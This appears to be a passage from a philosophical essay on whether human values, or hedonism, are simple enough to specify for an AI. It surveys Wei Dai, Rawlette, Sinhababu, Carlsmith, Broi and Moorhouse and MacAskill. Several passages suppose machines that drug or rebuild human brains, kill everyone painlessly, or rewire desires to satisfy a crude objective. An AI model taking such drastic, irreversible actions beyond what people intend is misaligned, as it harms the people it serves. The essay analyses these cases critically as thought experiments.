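A machine programmed to maximize pleasure would act differently depending on how its programmers defined pleasure. If they used the neuroscience of the time, pleasure would be a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to a sensation. The machine might then use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything we feel. Or it might rebuild our brains so that one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying still on the ground, gives us the most pleasure possible. If the programmers instead defined pleasure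 as any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds that each raise their signal to the highest number they can.

Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such futures as a sign that we value more than pleasure. But a reward signal could reach its maximum without anybody feeling anything, so a hedonist may value the tiny minds no more than Yudkowsky's smiley faces. The people lying on the ground are a better test, because they do feel as much pleasure as they can, and anyone who still objects to that future must value something besides pleasure.

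Other single principles fail in similar ways. A machine told to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. A machine told to satisfy human desires would have trouble because each person's desires are inconsistent and different people's desires conflict. It might be easier for the machine to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that the chapter doesn't prove that every moral theory would fail this way, and they list more than a dozen that they had no space to test.

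They then cite evidence that people don't know their own motives. In one study, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few men noticed, and many explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One man who had picked a solemn face gave the reason "I like her smile". In another study, researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half of the brain of a patient whose two halves were disconnected. He got up and walked away, explaining that he wanted a drink from the fridge. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not seen the word.

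This evidence supports the claim that our values are hard to specify, but not that they are complex, because people could be just as wrong about a simple motive. It also weakens part of the case for complexity, because people who invent reasons for choosing a face may also invent reasons for refusing a pleasure machine.

The chapter has more direct evidence of complexity in how the brain assigns value. One system repeats whatever has been rewarded, while another pursues goals by predicting the results of actions. The value the brain gives to a thing also shifts with what a person is looking at and whether they own it. Many of these complications look like quirks that people would be glad to lose.

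### Would reflection make our values simple?

An objector can accept all of this evidence and reply that it concerns only what people want now, and that in reflective equilibrium they might want far fewer things. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this possibility on LessWrong in *What's wrong with simplicity of value?* (2011). Yudkowsky's evolutionary account explains why people have many motives, but Dai did not think it showed that people would endorse them all. Most of our apparent values could be "mere behavior", which we would discard after enough thought.

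A commenter asked whether Dai would discard boredom. Dai said he might, since he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. He didn't like the idea of a future in which everyone enjoys the same thing forever, and he traced this to a dislike of things that are too easy. He thought that dislike probably came from little more than wanting to be seen as someone who likes a challenge, and he didn't want to base his real preferences on that. When he thought long enough about sympathy for other people, he also became unsure why he should keep it. He thought we need a reason to turn an intuition into a preference, but not to leave it out.

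This rule may also count against valuing pleasure. If sympathy needs a reason, so does pleasure, and a hedonist who says that pleasure is obviously worth having has given the kind of answer that Dai wouldn't accept for sympathy. Another commenter similarly thought that desires for varied experience and for the safety of loved ones were hardly more arbitrary than any version of hedonism exact enough to use, so he expected those desires and hedonism to survive or disappear together.

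The same commenter also thought that many values lead people to resist changing them. Suppose a father considers becoming someone who cares only about pleasure. He judges the change by his current values and sees that afterward he would neglect his children if that brought him more pleasure, so he refuses. Someone replied in the thread that many beliefs also lead people to resist changing them, and that this is little reason to keep them. A belief can be false however strongly people resist changing it. Whether the father's love for his children can be false in that way depends on whether moral realism is true. If it isn't, the objector has to explain what mistake the father is making.

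The outcome may also depend on where a person starts. One commenter said he would start by strengthening his safeguards against simplification, while Dai would start by weakening his, and they could end up with very different values. Dai agreed that people would probably diverge, even if they only thought things over and never altered their brains. He used this against Yudkowsky, who he thought assumed too readily that everyone would reach similar values. Divergence is equally a problem for an objector who says that everyone would end up wanting happiness. Dai himself claimed only that some people's values might turn out to be simple, and that nobody had shown otherwise.

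The commenter cousin_it tried to avoid the question of reflection with an example. If he asks an AI for a cheeseburger, he wants it to make one without killing the neighbor's dog for meat, which seems to require detailed knowledge of what people care about. Dai replied that a simple rule might be enough, such as a heavy penalty for anything significant, other than a cheeseburger, that crosses a boundary around the machine. He added that he wanted an AI that gave him what he really wanted, not just one that solved particular problems, and that what he really wanted could be simpler than the instructions for leaving the rest of the world alone.

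Muehlhauser and Helm recommend building AI around the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. They write that such values "might be simpler and easier to specify" than our present ones, which would support the objection. They wonder, for example, whether anyone who could choose their own preferences would still insist on regular ice cream. They also suggest that the brain's goal-directed system may contain a hidden utility function, which our habits keep us from acting on consistently.

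Their examples give little support to the idea that only one value would remain. Mary wants cake and wishes she didn't, so reflection would remove that desire. But Anthony, a sociopath, wishes he wanted to help other people, and Ryan, who lost his desire for his wife after a brain injury, wishes he had it back. Reflection would give each man a desire he lacks. Someone who gives up ice cream still values the other things on Frankena's list. A later comment on Dai's post suggests that reflection mostly ranks our desires. A novelist may disapprove of reading funny websites when she should be writing, but be happy to read them once she has finished the day's work.

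Arbital concedes that nobody can definitely establish the complexity thesis without first settling on a theory of what makes something valuable, such as reflective equilibrium. The same is true of the objector's claim that values are simple. Nobody has carried out the reflection, and Dai's report of his own thinking and Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill are each a single case.

### Complex values and simple futures

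A year earlier, in the January 2010 post "Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome", Dai had argued that the best future might not be complex even if our values are (summarized in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*). He reasoned that human values have many parts that don't reduce to one another, but most of them don't grow with the resources available, so the few that do could dominate the future.

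Suppose someone has ten values that add together. Nine of them, such as having good friends, can each contribute at most 100 points. The tenth contributes one point for every star system devoted to it. With a million star systems, the first nine contribute at most 900 points and the tenth contributes a million, over 99.9 percent of the total. If the tenth value is pleasure, a universe made almost entirely of hedonium would be close to the best possible outcome for this person, even though she isn't a hedonist.

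Dai also said that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes. This is true of how the outcomes look. An AI that wanted only hedonium might have to build starships, run factories and harvest stars. In terms of algorithmic complexity, however, there is a limit. Let U be a utility function and O a finite set of possible outcomes. A program can go through O, score each outcome with U and print the best one, o*. So, for some small constant c,

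K(o*) ≤ K(U) + K(O) + c.

The program might take longer than the age of the universe to finish, but running time doesn't count toward algorithmic complexity. If U and the set of possibilities O both have short descriptions, then so does the best outcome, however intricate it looks.

Dai concluded from his argument that if the parts of our values add together, we might get nearly all the possible value from an AI that had only the parts that grow with resources. This would give the objector a usable simple rule without having to show that people want only one thing. But it depends on the values adding. If value is fragile, leaving one part out could destroy the worth of the rest. Even if the values add, the 900 points that the AI could ignore might include the survival of everyone now alive.

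## Hedonists and moral realists answer, up to 2026

A hedonist who is also a moral realist can accept the evidence about wanting, liking and experience machines, because her claim is about what is good rather than what people want. The good may be simple even if people's desires are complicated, just as the planets followed a few short laws even when people held elaborate beliefs about the heavens.

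The claim that only knowledge is good is just as coherent as the claim that only pleasure is, so the hedonist needs a reason to favor pleasure. Most realist hedonists look for one in introspection.

### Observing that pleasure is good

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2022), holds that we observe basic moral facts whenever we enjoy something or suffer. Her argument comes to this:

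1. To be intrinsically good is, by definition, to have the felt quality that pleasant experiences share.
2. We are directly aware of that quality when we have such experiences.
3. Only experiences have felt qualities.
4. So we can observe that pleasure is intrinsically good, and nothing else is.

To support the definition, she imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. The scientist can describe colors and smells, but can describe one remaining quality only by calling it "good" or "positive".

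G. E. Moore's classic objection to such definitions is that "Is pleasure good?" seems an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette answers that "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. She says that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, although a disposition to enjoy torture is terrible. In her view, it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way.

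That does sound incoherent, but it shows at most that pleasure is good in some way, which Frankena accepted. Her definition also makes "Knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it" nonsensical, yet people seem to understand that sentence even if they disagree with it.

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, a physicist who has signed a notarized refusal to enter an experience machine. Allan, an altruist convinced of hedonism, drugs her, puts her in one anyway, and leaves a non-conscious android with her family. A neighbor, Wendell, sees this and judges that Allan has wronged her, however pleasant her new life is. Wendell also judges that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. The story raises the question of why he should keep one judgment and give up the other.

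Rawlette can tell Wendell that he is directly aware of the bath's pleasantness, and that pleasantness is goodness by definition. But Wendell isn't directly aware that the definition is correct. He would need a philosophical argument to persuade him of that, as he would about Phoebe's autonomy.

A hedonist might say instead that goodness is a further property, distinct from pleasure and everything else in the natural world. But then being aware of pleasure doesn't make us aware of its goodness. Carlsmith points out that if goodness belonged to eating bricks, pleasure would feel just as it does now and we would hold the same beliefs about it. The hedonist could add that introspection somehow detects this further property, but then Wendell could claim a similar power to detect that Allan acted wrongly.

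Carlsmith's reply shows that being directly aware of pleasure is not the same as being directly aware that pleasure is good. It doesn't show that hedonism is false, and he says there are other interesting arguments for hedonism.

### Distrusting every other moral judgment

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2022), relies on a comparison between ways of forming moral beliefs:

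1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

He compares introspection to Galileo's telescope. People had reason to trust the telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it was accurate about distant things on Earth. Introspection is likewise accurate about nonmoral matters, such as whether a sound seems loud, so he thinks we should trust it about the goodness of pleasure.

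Sinhababu's case against other moral judgments, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from disagreement. When two people disagree about an objective question, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. He cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats the hangings as a minor event in a happy ending.

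Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution for a similar purpose in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They argue that having an intuition is poor evidence for it if evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. Their argument applies to our sense that our own children matter more than strangers, because parents who felt it left more descendants. They don't think evolution explains the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since equal concern for strangers doesn't help to spread anyone's genes, and they conclude that we should trust it over partial intuitions.

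That conclusion is about whose good matters, and it doesn't establish that pleasure is the only good. Evolution explains our attachment to pleasure at least as easily as our attachment to our children, since animals that liked sugar and hated burns were more likely to survive and reproduce. To exempt pleasure from the argument, a hedonist has to say that we know its goodness in some better way, which brings back introspection and Carlsmith's objection.

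The argument from disagreement has a similar weakness. Most of Sinhababu's examples, such as genocide and slavery, are about how people may treat outsiders, and have little bearing on whether friendship is good. He replies that even universal agreement can come from an unreliable source. For example, parents everywhere have an interest in teaching their children to look after them in old age. But people who introspect on pleasure also disagree. In a comment on *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, Michael St. Jules says that some of them still don't believe pleasure is good, including tranquilists, who think that a mind free of suffering and craving lacks nothing.

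Philosophers also dispute how reliable introspection is in general. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that it is highly unreliable, even about our current experience. *Introspective Insecurity*, a reply to him, finds gaps in his argument but accepts that some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others.

Even if all three of Sinhababu's premises are true, "probably the only good thing" doesn't follow. If our belief in the value of friendship comes from an unreliable process, we have lost our evidence for it, but we haven't gained any evidence against it. Suppose each of two dozen other candidates has only a 3 percent chance of being good in itself, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them is good is

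1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.52.

In an earlier paper, Sinhababu says more cautiously that we should doubt moral facts unrelated to pleasure rather than reject them. Such doubt is a poor basis for irreversibly converting a galaxy to hedonium.

Sinhababu could appeal to simplicity. Chemists concluded that all water is H<sub>2</sub>O without testing every drop, and he thinks we may similarly conclude that goodness is pleasure. A commenter in the 2011 thread *What's wrong with simplicity of value* suggested that the usual arguments for preferring simple theories apply to facts but not to values. But if moral realism is true, values are facts, so a realist has a better claim to this preference than someone who is only describing what people want. Still, the chemists had samples of water from many places, all with the same composition, while Sinhababu relies on one example of goodness and has rejected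 the other apparent examples as unreliable.

### What realism leaves open

A realist can believe in many goods. Wendell may think it an objective fact that Allan wronged Phoebe. Werner's *Seeing What's Right and Wrong*, for instance, bases moral knowledge on perception, which gives no special place to pleasure. Realists believe there is a correct answer about what is good, but it could be as long as Frankena's list or much longer.

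Yudkowsky's reply to the realist is about the standard she uses to correct our desires. *Rationality Reading Group* summarizes one of his essays as saying that you can only examine how your mind works by using that same mind. In another passage, which Wei Dai quoted in 2011, he describes morality as "a project of renormalizing intuition", in which some intuitions tell us how to resolve conflicts among the others. A person who gives up friendship for a simple theory is acting on a taste for simple theories, which is also a human taste.

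The realist can answer that physicists use human minds too, and physics isn't about human minds. This is fair, and Yudkowsky's point doesn't refute realism. But it means she can't set all our values aside and consult the moral facts instead. She has to trust some human judgments to reject others, and she must explain why she trusts the ones she keeps.

Even if pleasure is the only good, that alone wouldn't make an AI pursue it. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could know every moral truth and still make paperclips. Sinhababu's second argument in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* defines the good as what *should* please every possible being that has pleasant or unpleasant feelings and takes them to represent reality. This definition doesn't cover a machine without feelings, and even a being it does cover may be pleased by the wrong things, as people often are.

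Rawlette illustrates the gap between information and motivation with a case from leprosy treatment. Leprosy destroys feeling in the hands and feet, so the physician Paul Brand developed gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients when they were injuring themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. His team then made the signal cause pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched the system off. Rawlette takes this as evidence that a warning has to feel bad to motivate us. Machines may not need feelings to act, but somebody has to make the information affect what they do, which for a hedonist means telling an AI what pleasure is.

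### Defining pleasure for a machine

David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) calls for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with lifelong bliss. Many people find futures built around bliss repellent, but Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, thinks they are picturing the wrong thing. In his view, the best possible pleasure would be, from the inside, "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and nothing like being a lab rat on a heroin drip.

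Pearce also believes that classical computers can't be conscious, because they can't solve the "binding problem" of how separate processes combine into one unified experience. On his view, a galaxy full of computer programs designed to feel bliss would contain no bliss. A hedonist who thinks programs can feel might regard the same galaxy as the best possible future. Both think pleasure is good, but this agreement wouldn't help an engineer choose between their plans.

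The philosopher Murat Aydede defines sensory pleasure functionally, by what it does rather than what it is made of. He proposes that it is a complex modification of incoming sensory information, such as filtering or amplifying it, that influences the subject's priorities and makes some of the information available to conscious thought and desire. A spam filter also modifies incoming information in a way that changes what a program does next. The reference to conscious thought presumably excludes the spam filter, but then the engineer needs a definition of consciousness. Aydede's definition also leaves out nonsensory pleasures, such as enjoying a joke or a proof.

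A definition of this kind may create a deeper problem for hedonism. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, supposes that the feeling of pleasure reduces to some physical or functional state. He argues that such a state would be essentially motivational and would motivate us, among other things, to seek pleasure itself. If so, pleasure always involves something like a desire for it, and its value comes from being desired unless some other feature makes it valuable. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had already concluded from an older version of the argument that if being desired is what makes pleasure good, other things we desire must be good too.

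The blogger Tim Cooijmans had wondered in *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2014), a hedonist reply to Yudkowsky, whether hedonism and the view that we should satisfy preferences might be two representations of the same thing. If Broi is right, the two views are at least closer than they look, and the hedonist can't easily dismiss Phoebe's preference for real physics.

The weak point in Broi's argument is the premise that pleasure is essentially motivational. The rats that had lost their dopamine look like a counterexample, since they seemed to enjoy sweet solutions but never sought food. Broi might say that licking their lips shows a small motivation to continue. That would save his premise, but the desire involved in pleasure would then be so minimal that it's hard to see how it could be the source of all of pleasure's value.

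Broi suggests that hedonists could instead deny that pleasure reduces to anything physical or functional. Pleasure could then be intrinsically valuable, and brain states would only accompany it. But an AI can only arrange matter, so its designers would have to give it a physical sign of pleasure and hope that the sign stayed accurate. The evidence for such a sign comes from humans and other animals, and hedonium would be very different from both.

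### How to add it up

A commenter in the 2011 thread listed further questions that anyone proposing a utilitarian formula has to answer. Is a being ten times more valuable if its reward register, the part of a computer that stores its reward, holds a number ten times larger? If we gradually strip the memory and intelligence from an AI whose pleasure we value, when does its pleasure stop counting?

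If a thousand computers run exactly the same blissful mind, they might contain a thousand pleasures or just one. If every copy counts, the best plan may be to find the single best experience and repeat it everywhere, which is the future without boredom that Yudkowsky feared. If duplicates add nothing, the AI has to keep making new kinds of happy minds, so the future would be varied even though nobody valued variety itself.

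Averages and totals also conflict. Ten billion people with 8 units of pleasure each have a higher average than a trillion people with 1 unit each, but the trillion people have over twelve times the total. Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, favors the total because she thinks pursuing anything else would arbitrarily ignore the goodness of some experiences. But if the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many happy beings, adding or removing a billion leaves the total infinite, so the formula gives no reason to do anything.

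These questions don't show that the correct formula is long. Suppose there are five of them, with ten possible answers each. That makes 100,000 versions of hedonism, and about 17 bits are enough to specify one. The difficulty is knowing which one is correct. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each answer, independently, has a 59 percent chance of getting all five right (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59).

The commenter added that utilitarians had made little progress on such questions in sixty years. Dai replied in *What's wrong with simplicity of value* that until recently they'd had little reason to try, and that science might help identify pleasure and pain. He also asked whether a person with no intuition about a question, such as one about infinite worlds, might be indifferent between the answers. That is a good reply for someone who thinks her values would become simple after reflection, since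 if she doesn't care how copies count, no answer is wrong for her. But a realist can't use it, because if there is a fact about whether a thousand copies contain a thousand pleasures, she can be wrong about it even if she is indifferent.

### A simple value can be a narrow target

Even a hedonist with the right formula for value shouldn't expect a good future by default. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond. They point out that rich lives of striving and friendship might be a tremendous waste of resources if only conscious experience matters, because those resources could have supported "happiness machines". But a future full of happiness machines might lose almost everything of value if other things matter too.

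Their toy model treats the value V of the future as a product of N factors, each drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. The chance that V exceeds some value v is

P(V > v) = 1 − v(1 + L + L<sup>2</sup>/2 + L<sup>3</sup>/6 + L<sup>4</sup>/24), where L = −ln v.

So half of all futures score below about 0.009, and only a quarter score above 0.034. One in a thousand scores above 0.48, which Moorhouse and MacAskill treat as the score of the best feasible future in this example. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half that score, and by the same formula only about 1.6 percent of futures do.

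A simple value can be a product of factors. Total pleasure, for example, is the number of minds times how long each lasts times how much it enjoys each moment. A future that does badly on any one of these loses most of the possible pleasure, however well it does on the others.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the factors are independent. A society's wisdom might affect how well it does on all of them. In the extreme case where all five always have the same score, the average value rises to 1/6, and about 13 percent of futures are mostly great, which is still a minority but eight times the share when the factors are independent.

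Scale makes it even harder to achieve most of the possible value on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call unbounded linear views, such as standard total hedonism, where twice the resources can produce twice the value without limit. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. The civilization would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the best way, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others. The most efficient arrangement might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, and a linear view implies copying it as many times as possible.

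Such a view also implies that extreme gambles are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia, confined to our solar system, with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. About 10<sup>22</sup> stars are within reach, so even if the utopia made perfect use of its one star, the gamble would have roughly 10<sup>17</sup> times the utopia's expected value.

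Their estimates assume that nobody is trying especially hard to bring about the best outcome. An AI given the hedonist's formula would try as hard as it could, so it might hit even a narrow target. But an AI given a mistaken formula, such as one that counted any reward signal as pleasure, would pursue it just as hard.
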